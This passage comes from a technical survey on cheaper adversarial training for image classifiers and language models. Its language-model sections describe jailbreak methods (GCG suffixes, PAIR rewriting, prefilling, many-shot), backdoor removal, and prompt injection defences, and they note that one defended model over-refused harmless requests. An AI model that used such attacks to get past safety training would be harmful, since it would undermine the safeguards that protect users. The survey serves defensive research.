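|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 33 | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 135 | 14.87 ± 3.77% |
| FGSM, random start | 32 | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 135 | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
| N-FGSM | 32 | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 136 | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| GradAlign | 94 | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 599 | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
| ELLE | 49 | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 321 | 18.81 ± 0.21% |
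| LIET | 43 | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 191 | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
| PGD | 116 | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 476 | 17.04 ± 0.08% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 117 | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 476 | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

LIET, a 2025 method that removes information about the label during training, came within half a point of the best PGD result on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeded it on Tiny-ImageNet, in about 40% of the time. N-FGSM was faster still but one to three points less robust than the best PGD result. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The last row is the fair comparison because it uses averaged weights, as the single-step methods do, and the best single-step methods match it.

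GradAlign loses its speed advantage over PGD as images grow. It took 2.8 times as long as plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet. PGD took 3.5 times as long as FGSM on both datasets, as expected if the number of attack steps does not depend on image size. Memory can also become a problem. One method that starts from stored perturbations needed 18.6 gigabytes on Tiny-ImageNet, four times as much as N-FGSM.

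The large spread in ELLE's CIFAR-10 results is consistent with two runs near 47% and one failed run near 3%. By the same arithmetic, the network from the failed run would still have scored about 37% against 50 PGD steps. If so, even a long PGD test can badly overstate the robustness of a network trained with single-step attacks.

Other recent fixes do about as well as LIET. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the norm in which FGSM takes its step, which adds 2% to training time. With a noisy start and a penalty for inconsistent predictions added, the method reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack in the same benchmark.

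Pan combines his safeguard with a method that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. The method scored 50.45% on CIFAR-10, level with PGD, and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, 0.7 points above PGD. A CIFAR-10 run took 63 minutes, about half as long as PGD. The safeguard never activated on Tiny-ImageNet, so the gain there came from the penalties. Pan had to tune their strength separately for each dataset, and the strength that worked best on CIFAR-10 gave an accuracy of only 7.8% on Tiny-ImageNet.

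### Larger budgets and larger images

The evidence for single-step training is strongest for small images at 8/255. The original method fails at a slightly larger budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that on CIFAR-10, a random start raises the largest budget at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Free training also collapsed at larger budgets. At 16/255, single-step training with a random start reached 22.24% robust accuracy even when they stopped it before the collapse, while ten-step PGD reached 30.65%. GradAlign avoided the collapse at these budgets and came close to PGD, but it took longer to train. The 2026 comparisons used only 8/255, so they do not show whether the newer fixes work at larger budgets.

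The main test on full-size photographs is still from 2020, when Wong and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet in 12 hours with four RTX 2080 Ti cards. They resized images to 160 pixels for the first six epochs, used a larger size for the next six, and used full-size images for the last three. An epoch took 20 minutes at the smallest size and 96 minutes at the largest. Much of the time saved therefore came from using smaller images for the first 12 epochs.

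At a budget of 2/255, the network kept 43.43% accuracy under attack, as much as free training achieved in 52 hours. At 4/255, it kept 30.18%, compared with 31.08% for free training, and its clean accuracy was five points lower than free training's. The experiment did not include PGD training. In separate tests by Shafahi and colleagues, two-step PGD reached 36.3% at 4/255, which suggests a second step may be worthwhile on ImageNet, although the two studies used different schedules.

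The smaller ImageNet budget does not necessarily make the task easier for a single step. A 4/255 change at every pixel of a 224×224 image has 3.5 times the ℓ2 length of an 8/255 change at every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. It is encouraging that the ImageNet runs did not collapse, but they lasted only 15 epochs, and FGSM runs on CIFAR-10 often collapse after about 20.

In Wang and colleagues' larger ImageNet experiments, extra attack steps helped only in the short final stage of training. For large images, using a single step for most of training and a few steps at the end is therefore better supported than using a single step throughout.

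### Training a model for planning

Adversarial training has uses other than defence, and one step may be enough for some of them. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) applied it to world models, networks that predict how an environment will change after an action. A planner can choose actions by gradient descent through such a model, but it tends to find sequences that succeed in the model and fail in the real environment. The paper fine-tuned the model on FGSM perturbations of its actions and of its internal description of the scene, starting from random points with a step of 1.25ε. This smoothed the loss that the planner minimises.

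They compared one step with two and three on two simulated navigation tasks:

| Attack in training | Maze: minutes per epoch | Maze: success | Two rooms: minutes per epoch | Two rooms: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 120 | 94% | 14 | 94% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 165 | 96% | 20 | 90% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 201 | 94% | 24 | 94% |

Extra steps brought no consistent benefit. If each figure comes from 50 attempts, as in the main experiments, the largest difference is two attempts. The study measured how often plans succeeded without an adversary trying to disrupt them, so a loss of robustness to stronger attacks could have gone unnoticed. It also perturbed a compact description from a frozen image encoder, not the pixels. The result is good evidence that one step can smooth a model's predictions, but little evidence about whether it can protect a classifier of large images.

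## The case for searching a smaller space

In Agrawal and colleagues' planning experiments, the attack changed a compact description of the scene instead of its pixels. Other groups have similarly tried to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by confining the search to fewer or smoother directions, or by moving it to a space where gradients can guide it. This saves little computation on images but a great deal on language models, where the usual attack has to search over combinations of words. The risk is that a real attacker is not limited to the space used in training.

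### Fewer directions

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) starts from the observation that adversarial examples are abundant in low-dimensional subspaces. Attackers who could query an image classifier but not see its gradients found adversarial examples by searching only smooth, low-frequency patterns, or only directions that a second network had learned. Johnson and Rim look for useful directions in the classifier's own weights. If a few directions account for most successful attacks, searching the others wastes effort.

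How much a restricted attack loses depends on where the input gradient points. When the loss is close to linear, the strongest attack with an ℓ2 budget ε raises it by ε times the length of the gradient g. An attack confined to k directions can use only Pg, the part of the gradient that lies in them. For k random directions out of d,

$$\frac{\|Pg\|_2}{\|g\|_2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}.$$

An attack restricted to 100 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image keeps 18% of the gradient's length, so it does less than a fifth of the possible damage. An attacker who uses only the other 2,972 directions keeps 98%. Training against a restricted attack can therefore work only if the chosen directions contain most of the gradient, or if robustness in those directions spreads to the others.

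Directions that describe the data well may not be the right ones for the attack to search. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) restricted the training attack on CIFAR-10 to the directions in which the images vary most. With the top 100 directions, clean accuracy reached 96.17%, but robustness did not improve. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) used directions computed from the gradients of another network. An attack in a linear subspace built from these directions worked about as well as the baseline, while one in a nonlinear subspace learned by a neural network worked much better.

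Even with the right directions, searching a smaller space saves little computation on images, because a PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass whether the attack uses a hundred directions or three thousand. Wang and colleagues' low-resolution first stage does save computation, because the network processes a smaller image.

### Why text is harder to search

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. One kind adds a suffix, a string of tokens chosen by an algorithm, to the request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

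Gradients help less with text than with images, because a small step from one token doesn't lead to another token. The standard suffix attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest replacements but must then test many of them with forward passes. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues used GCG to build R2D2, the first successful adversarial training method for language models. To save time, R2D2 does not recompute every attack at every update.

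### Perturbing word embeddings

The first layer of a language model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of typically several thousand numbers. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) perturb these vectors directly. The space they search still has many dimensions. A 50-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per token has about 205,000 values, more than a 224-by-224-pixel color photograph. But the attack stays close to the original embeddings and can follow the gradient in ten steps.

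Their main method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big].$$

Here x is a harmful request, y a refusal, ŷ a harmful answer, and f the probability the model gives to an answer. The attack chooses δ to make ŷ as likely as possible while moving each token's embedding by no more than ε in the ℓ2 norm, where ε is between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's size. The first bracket makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under attack. The last term trains the model on ordinary conversations, since otherwise it could learn to refuse everything.

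A second method, CAPO, does not need ordinary conversations in its training data. It trains the model under attack to prefer the refusal more strongly, by a set margin, than the original model did without an attack. Using a set margin discourages large departures from the original model.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to compute one attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
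| Examples per update | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Total passes | 165.6 million | 0.23 million | 0.55 million |

Xhonneux and colleagues report a 299-fold saving, which matches the total for CAPO. By the same count, CAT needed about 700 times fewer passes than R2D2. But R2D2 processed 22 times as many examples as CAPO, so much of the difference comes from its longer run. Per example, CAPO's saving is only about 13-fold, because R2D2 reuses attacks.

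Training against embedding attacks also protected models against attacks in text. One CAPO model, based on Phi-3-mini, resisted every attempt by GCG and two other attacks on 40 harmful requests. Fine-tuning without an attack did not improve robustness, so the gain depended on the perturbations. A single attack step gave about the same robustness as ten, but reduced usefulness slightly more. Robustness to embedding attacks and to GCG correlated at 0.99 across models, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points.

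The CAT models also remained more useful than the R2D2 model, which refused harmless requests such as "Tell me a story". Standard knowledge tests did not reveal this because they omit the chat formatting that marks a user's message, and R2D2 refused far more often when that formatting was present.

A perturbed embedding generally doesn't correspond to any token, so it isn't obvious why this protection should carry over to text. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) proved an upper bound on a model's error under attacks on its original inputs, and the bound falls as the embedding budget in training grows. The proof covers only simplified transformers that solve linear regression problems, so it offers a possible explanation for real language models but doesn't guarantee the same result.

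### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reasoned that later layers represent more abstract features, so a small change there might stand in for many different changes to the text. Let f be the layers before the attack and g the layers after it. Training then solves

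$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big), \qquad \delta_i=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,\hat y_i\big).$$

The attack searches for the activations that make the harmful answer ŷ most likely, and training makes the refusal y likely at those activations. In practice, the attack changed activations at four layers at once, each with its own budget, and only at the prompt's tokens.

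The table compares ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B with a version that added attacks on both embeddings and hidden layers. It shows how often four kinds of attack succeeded, along with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. A prefilling attack supplies the start of the model's answer, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

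| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot with GCG | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9% |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.3% |

Training with the latent attacks took nine times as many passes as refusal training alone. On Llama-2-7B, R2D2 took 6,558 times as many passes as refusal training, and the latent method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. The reduction in processor time was much smaller, at about 36-fold. The Llama-3 comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of attack.

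Latent attacks have a clearer advantage when the defender doesn't know what input to search for. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone plants by tampering with a model's training to make it misbehave. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove five backdoors without knowing the triggers. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour safe answers over harmful ones, helped little and made one backdoor stronger. Adding latent attacks greatly reduced the harmful behaviour for all five. For one trigger, the average safety score rose from −8.7 to 2.7.

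### Retests with attacks in text

The early tests were too favourable. In *MixAT*, Dékány and colleagues (2025) tested these defences against a wider set of text attacks and counted how many of 40 harmful requests succeeded with at least one attack. They also measured how many of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking requests each model answered. The table gives their results for Zephyr-7B, with estimated training costs.

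| Training method | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% | $20 |
| Latent (more robust of two versions) | 20.0% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 38.4% | $8 |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
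| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

CAT blocked most suffix attacks but not rewritten requests. In the original study, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against CAT and 40% against R2D2, almost the reverse of these results. Both studies used only 40 requests, and PAIR's success depends on what the attacking model happens to write, but a disagreement this large makes either figure hard to rely on. The saving in the cost column is also smaller than the saving in pass counts, with CAT's figure about a tenth of R2D2's.

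Results for latent training were difficult to reproduce. For the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests. When Dékány and colleagues retrained the model with the public code, the figure was 67.5%. On Zephyr-7B, the more robust version lost most of its ability to answer simple science questions.

MixAT combines the two kinds of search. For about half of the training batches, it first paraphrases the harmful request persuasively and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase, so the embedding attack starts from text that an attacker might use. Each update took about 50% longer than with CAT, but MixAT needed fewer updates. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, at least one attack succeeded on 7.5% of requests after MixAT, compared with 82.5% after CAT. The MixAT model still refused more than half of the harmless requests.

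Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of MixAT's training examples made training take about eight times as long on the same processor. On Zephyr-7B, the number of requests on which at least one attack succeeded fell from six to three, too small a difference to show a reliable gain.

Another way to improve these methods is to give more weight to the examples on which the attack does the most damage. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* with little extra computation, and cut the average attack success rate for CAPO on Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version of CAT with the new weighting resisted all the attacks in the test but scored only 65% on harmless queries.

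Training on embedding attacks did not help in one recent test. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. During training, they added ten adjustable vectors to the hidden instructions, in three positions, and optimised them for five or ten steps. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a model trained on fixed text attacks. In one position, increasing the steps from five to ten lowered the model's score on a knowledge test from 45.2% to 25.9%. The attack evaluation used only fixed attacks, so embedding training might compare better against an attacker who adapts.

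Chen and colleagues went back to searching over text, with up to 240 attempts per training example, and saved the attacks for reuse. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on the saved attacks with a new loss function. An adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against this model, compared with 78.8% against an earlier defence. Developers can therefore share the computation used for a text search instead of avoiding the search.

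### Training on short suffixes to resist long ones

A defender can also keep the search in text but use shorter suffixes. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that training on suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to resist suffixes of length M. If 20 tokens in training were enough against 100-token attacks, 40 would be enough against 400-token attacks.

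The argument comes from a simplified model of a prompt as a list of N solved regression examples followed by a question. The attacker adds M examples to the end and may shift each one by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. For a transformer with a single linear attention layer, the error under attack is at most of order

$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4},$$

where d is the number of values in one example, not in the whole prompt. Only the last term depends on the attack's length, and it stays the same if M_train grows in proportion to √M_test.

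The proof assumes Gaussian data, a particular starting point for the weights, training to convergence, and suffixes not much longer than the prompt. Training also minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. The result describes how an upper bound grows, so it doesn't give the number of tokens a real model needs.

Fu and colleagues then trained five language models against GCG with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When the test attack was also GCG, the correlation between attack success and √M_test/M_train was above 0.7 for every model. This is evidence that attack success rises with M_test and falls with M_train, but it is weaker evidence for the square root, because other ratios that rise and fall in the same way would probably correlate with success too. With other suffix attacks, the correlation often disappeared,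 in many cases because training had already reduced their success to almost zero.

Shorter suffixes moderately reduced training time. Training Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes. These times fit a fixed period of about nine hours plus 14 minutes per token, so even very short suffixes would leave most of the fixed time.

The square-root rule does not carry over directly to large images or long signals because it applies to an attacker who controls only the end of the input, whereas an ℓ∞ attack on an image can change every value. Lengthening the training suffixes also did little against a different kind of attack. PAIR succeeded on 84% of requests against the original Vicuna-7B, 42% after training with 20-token suffixes and 55% after training with 50-token ones.

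## The case for penalising sensitivity

Training on attacked examples makes the loss flatter around each training input, whether the attack searches the whole input space or only part of it. If the network's robustness comes from this flatness, training could produce the flatness directly by penalising how steeply the loss rises near each input. Computing the penalty takes a few passes through the network and replaces the K-step search.

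### From an attack to a gradient penalty

Let g be the input gradient of the loss L at an input x. For a small change δ,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta .$$

The attacker chooses δ to make g·δ as large as the budget allows. With an ℓ∞ budget, the best change is the FGSM step, which raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. With an ℓ2 budget, the best change points along g and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. For any norm, the loss rises by ε times the dual norm of g, which is the largest value of g·δ that a change of size 1 can produce. The ℓ1 norm is dual to ℓ∞, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

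Take a classifier with two inputs and the score 2x₁ − x₂, and an example of the positive class with a score of 1. The loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), is 0.313, and the input gradient is (−0.538, 0.269). With ε = 0.1, the ℓ∞ attack is δ = (−0.1, 0.1), and the predicted rise in loss is 0.1 × 0.538 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.081. The penalty is an ℓ1 norm because the attack can change every input by the full ε. An ℓ2 attack with the same ε cannot change both inputs by that much, so its predicted rise is only 0.060.

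Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used this result to connect adversarial training with gradient penalties. If half of the training loss comes from clean examples and half from attacked ones, the total is approximately L + (ε/2)‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the dual norm of the gradient. For small ε, training on this mix with FGSM examples is therefore equivalent to adding an ℓ1 gradient penalty. Training only on attacked examples, as PGD training does, doubles the penalty's weight to ε. Their experiments supported the equivalence for very small ε, and a penalty in one norm also helped against attacks in others. In untrained networks, the gradient's ℓ1 norm grows with √d, so the penalty acts directly on the effect of input size.

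The approximation gets worse as the budget grows, even for the two-input classifier:

| ε | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.0082 |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

### Double backpropagation

Gradient penalties are older than adversarial examples for neural networks. Drucker and Le Cun proposed them in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new data, and called the method double backpropagation. The first forward and backward passes give the input gradient, which the program reduces to a single number, such as the sum of its absolute values. To find how each weight affects that number, the program must differentiate the whole calculation, including its backward pass. This takes more memory than PGD training because the program has to keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass.

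*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) counts five passes per batch for training with a gradient penalty, compared with eight for three-step PGD training. Single-step adversarial training needs only four, so a gradient penalty is not the fastest option.

As with PGD training, the number of passes does not depend on the input dimension d. One backward pass gives the derivatives with respect to all input values, and the penalty combines them into one number before the second differentiation. The number of passes can still underestimate the measured training time. GradAlign, which also differentiates twice, became slower relative to FGSM on larger images.

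Penalties that use more derivatives can require much more computation. The Jacobian contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input, and computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. The Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss, has d² entries for an input with d dimensions, or 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 image and 23 billion for a 224-pixel image. Practical curvature penalties therefore measure curvature in only a few directions.

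Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoided the second differentiation. They computed the gradient, took a short step of length h along its direction u, and ran the network again. The change in the loss gives the squared length of the gradient:

$$\|g\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x+hu)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

They report that training on ImageNet took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, about 50% longer than ordinary training.

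### When small gradients mislead

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient in small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and images of letters. The penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks, and at large budgets they usually did better than networks trained on FGSM examples. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez also chose the strength of the penalty by its results against transferred examples, which favoured the penalty in that test.

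They also tested defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one. On two of the datasets, the distilled network's gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so FGSM left the images unchanged. The apparent robustness disappeared when they used adversarial examples made for other networks. A gradient penalty could in principle also make a network appear robust when it isn't.

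Finlay and Oberman give a condition that shows what else a network needs. Define the loss ℓ as the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the correct class, so that a prediction is correct when ℓ is negative. No change of size ε can then fool the network if

$$\frac{-\ell(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_*} \;\ge\; \varepsilon ,$$

where the star marks the dual norm and ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within the budget. Dividing all the outputs by ten makes the gradient ten times smaller, but it shrinks the margin −ℓ(x) and the error ω(ε) equally, so the network is no more robust than before. A network can also have a small gradient at x and a steep rise just beyond it, in which case ω(ε) is large. For real networks ω(ε) can only be estimated, so the condition does not give a certificate in practice.

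### Penalising curvature

Penalising curvature is one way to keep ω(ε) small. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) found that a few epochs of training on attacked images greatly reduced the curvature of the loss. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy against FGSM but only 0.2% against 20 PGD steps. After the additional training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. PGD had little advantage over FGSM because the loss had become almost linear.

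To explain the link with robustness, they approximated the loss by a quadratic function. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the prediction, g the gradient and ν the largest curvature. The shortest ℓ2 change that fools the network then has a length of at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

If ‖g‖ and c are both 1, this distance is 1 for a flat loss surface, 0.5 for a curvature of 4, and 0.25 for a curvature of 24. Two networks with identical gradients can therefore differ fourfold in the distance the bound guarantees.

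Their method, CURE, compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient a short distance h away and penalises the squared difference:

$$\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\|^2 .$$

The direction z follows the signs of the input gradient. One direction may be enough because the gradient tends to point in the direction of greatest curvature. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for random directions in 3,072 dimensions.

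CURE needs two backward passes to compute its penalty, compared with about ten for a strong attack, although differentiating the penalty with respect to the weights takes further computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used it to fine-tune normally trained networks for 20 epochs. Against 20 PGD steps at 8/255, a wide network reached 41.4% accuracy with CURE and 45.8% with PGD training, while a smaller network reached 36.3% and 43.7%.

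The wide network's robustness was probably real and not a result of gradient masking, though it was lower than with PGD training. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that does not use gradients was weaker, leaving 44.5%. A later test with a stronger attack gave accuracies of 37.57% for a published CURE network and 44.54% for a PGD-trained one.

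### Penalising departures from linearity

That later test comes from Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. They argue that adversarial training becomes prohibitively expensive as networks and inputs grow, but that shortening the attack leads to gradient masking. Their method keeps a short search, but uses it to find the point where the linear approximation is worst:

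$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)\big| .$$

The training loss adds two penalties at that point, one for γ and one for the size of the first-order change in the loss, |δ·∇L(x)|. Together they limit how much the loss can rise anywhere in the budget, provided the search finds the true maximum. On ImageNet, dropping the gradient term lowered robust accuracy from 47.0% to 41.3%, so keeping the loss linear was not enough if it could still be steep.

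With only two search steps on CIFAR-10, penalising γ alone gave 44.50% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, while ordinary PGD training with two steps gave 0.00%. With one step, the method also failed, at 1.60%. The method's best CIFAR-10 result, 52.81%, used 15 steps, so it did not come from a shorter search.

The savings were larger on ImageNet. At 4/255, a penalised 152-layer network using two search steps trained in seven hours on 128 of Google's TPU processors and scored 47.0%. PGD training with 30 steps took 36 hours and scored 39.7%. The penalised network also had higher clean accuracy, 72.7% compared with 69.2%. These accuracies come from the first 1,000 test images, so each has a margin of error of about three points.

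PGD training may not have needed thirty steps. In the same paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, it reached 45.91% with four steps and 46.14% with sixteen. If four steps are also enough on ImageNet, most of the fivefold speedup would disappear. Qin and colleagues did not run that comparison or measure how training time changes with image size.

### A test on full-size photographs

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the simplest gradient penalty and tested it on 224-pixel ImageNet photographs. Their training loss was

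$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 ,$$

with ε = 4/255. Dividing by σ = 0.225 converts the budget to the scale on which the network receives its pixels. The first-order theory would give both terms a weight of 1, so they penalised the gradient somewhat more strongly than the theory suggests. The network was a Swin transformer, which compares image patches within small windows. It never saw an attacked image during training. Both robust networks started from the same kind of pretrained network and trained for 100 epochs, and the accuracies under attack come from AutoAttack:

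| Training | Seconds per batch | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 1.85 | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 2.94 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Training with the penalty took 63% as long as PGD training and reached 92% of PGD training's robust accuracy at 4/255. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

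Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and doubling the number of iterations in its other attacks fooled the network on only 0.02% more of the images. Adversarial examples made for the PGD-trained network were also less effective against the penalised network than examples made for it directly. If the penalty had merely hidden the gradients, the transferred examples would probably have worked better.

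Single-step training needs fewer passes but was less reliable in this setting. FGSM with a random start collapsed after epoch 43 of 100, while the network trained with the gradient penalty did not collapse. Just before the collapse, the FGSM network was already 0.8 points less robust than the penalised one. For long training runs on large images, stability may therefore be a better reason than speed to choose a penalty.

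**Smooth activations.** Earlier gradient penalties had done poorly on large datasets, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this mainly to the activation function. ReLU, the usual choice, replaces negative values with zero and has a kink there. A ReLU network is linear in pieces, so its input gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries. Gradient descent works poorly on a penalty that can jump in this way. GELU and SiLU are similar functions without the kink. They swapped the activations in a 50-layer convolutional network and trained each version for 50 epochs:

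| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | PGD: clean | PGD: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth activations added about 23 points to the penalised network's robust accuracy but only one or two to the PGD-trained network's. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had partly avoided the kinks by comparing gradients at points a finite distance apart, and Qin and colleagues had already used a smooth activation. Training also failed when the initial learning rate was too high or without an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step for each weight separately.

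On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and three-step PGD training reached 42.05%. Both figures are well below the best results for PGD training in other studies, so they are weaker evidence of how the penalty would compare with a well-tuned baseline.

The direction of the gradient also seems to matter. The input gradient is strongest along the edges of objects in robust networks, but in flat regions in ordinary ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align the gradients of its class scores with image edges, without penalising their size. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with zero for ordinary training. Penalising size alone may therefore leave out something useful.

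### The low-rank Householder method

All of these penalties differentiate the loss with respect to the input. Johnson and Rim proposed one in August 2026 that does not. It starts from a way of writing ReLU as matrix multiplication. ReLU averages a vector z with its absolute value |z|, and |z| is a mirror image of z. A Householder reflection, which flips a vector across a plane, can produce this mirror image. If v is the unit vector in the direction of z − |z|, then

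$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12\big(z+|z|\big) = (I - vv^{\top})\,z .$$

For z = (2, −3, −4), the direction is v = (0, −0.6, −0.8), and removing the part of z along v leaves (2, 0, 0), as ReLU does. With this substitution, the network becomes one fixed linear map (plus constants) and a correction that depends on the input. The correction is called "low-rank" because it has at most one direction per activation layer. Johnson and Rim suspected that adversarial examples exploit these few directions.

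Their training method penalises the correction as follows:

1. Run the input through the network. At each activation layer, record the difference ReLU(z) − z, which is (0, 3, 4) in the example.
2. Send this difference through the remaining layers with their activations left out. The result is a vector φ in the space of the network's outputs, one for each activation layer.
3. Add γφ to the network's actual output, where γ is a random number between −1 and 1. Compute the loss of the shifted output, with the network's own original prediction as the label.
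4. Add up these losses over the layers, add the weighted sum to the ordinary loss, and update the weights with one backward pass.

The penalty is small when the correction cannot change the predicted class. Passing the recorded differences back through the earlier layers' weights gives the matching directions in the input space. Johnson and Rim used these directions to test their suspicion about adversarial examples, though the training method does not need them.

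With a perturbation budget of 0.1 times each image's ℓ2 length, AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% of MNIST test images against a small convolutional network. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in seven particular directions of the 784-dimensional input space lowered the success rate to 9.20%. Removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.42%. Most of the successful attacks therefore depended on the seven particular directions.

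But those directions are not enough to build a strong attack. Moving images along one direction at a time, by up to three times the budget, fooled the network on 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random directions. Many successful attacks probably combine several directions or follow the loss into regions where the expansion no longer applies.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. All three robust networks trained at a relative budget of 0.075.

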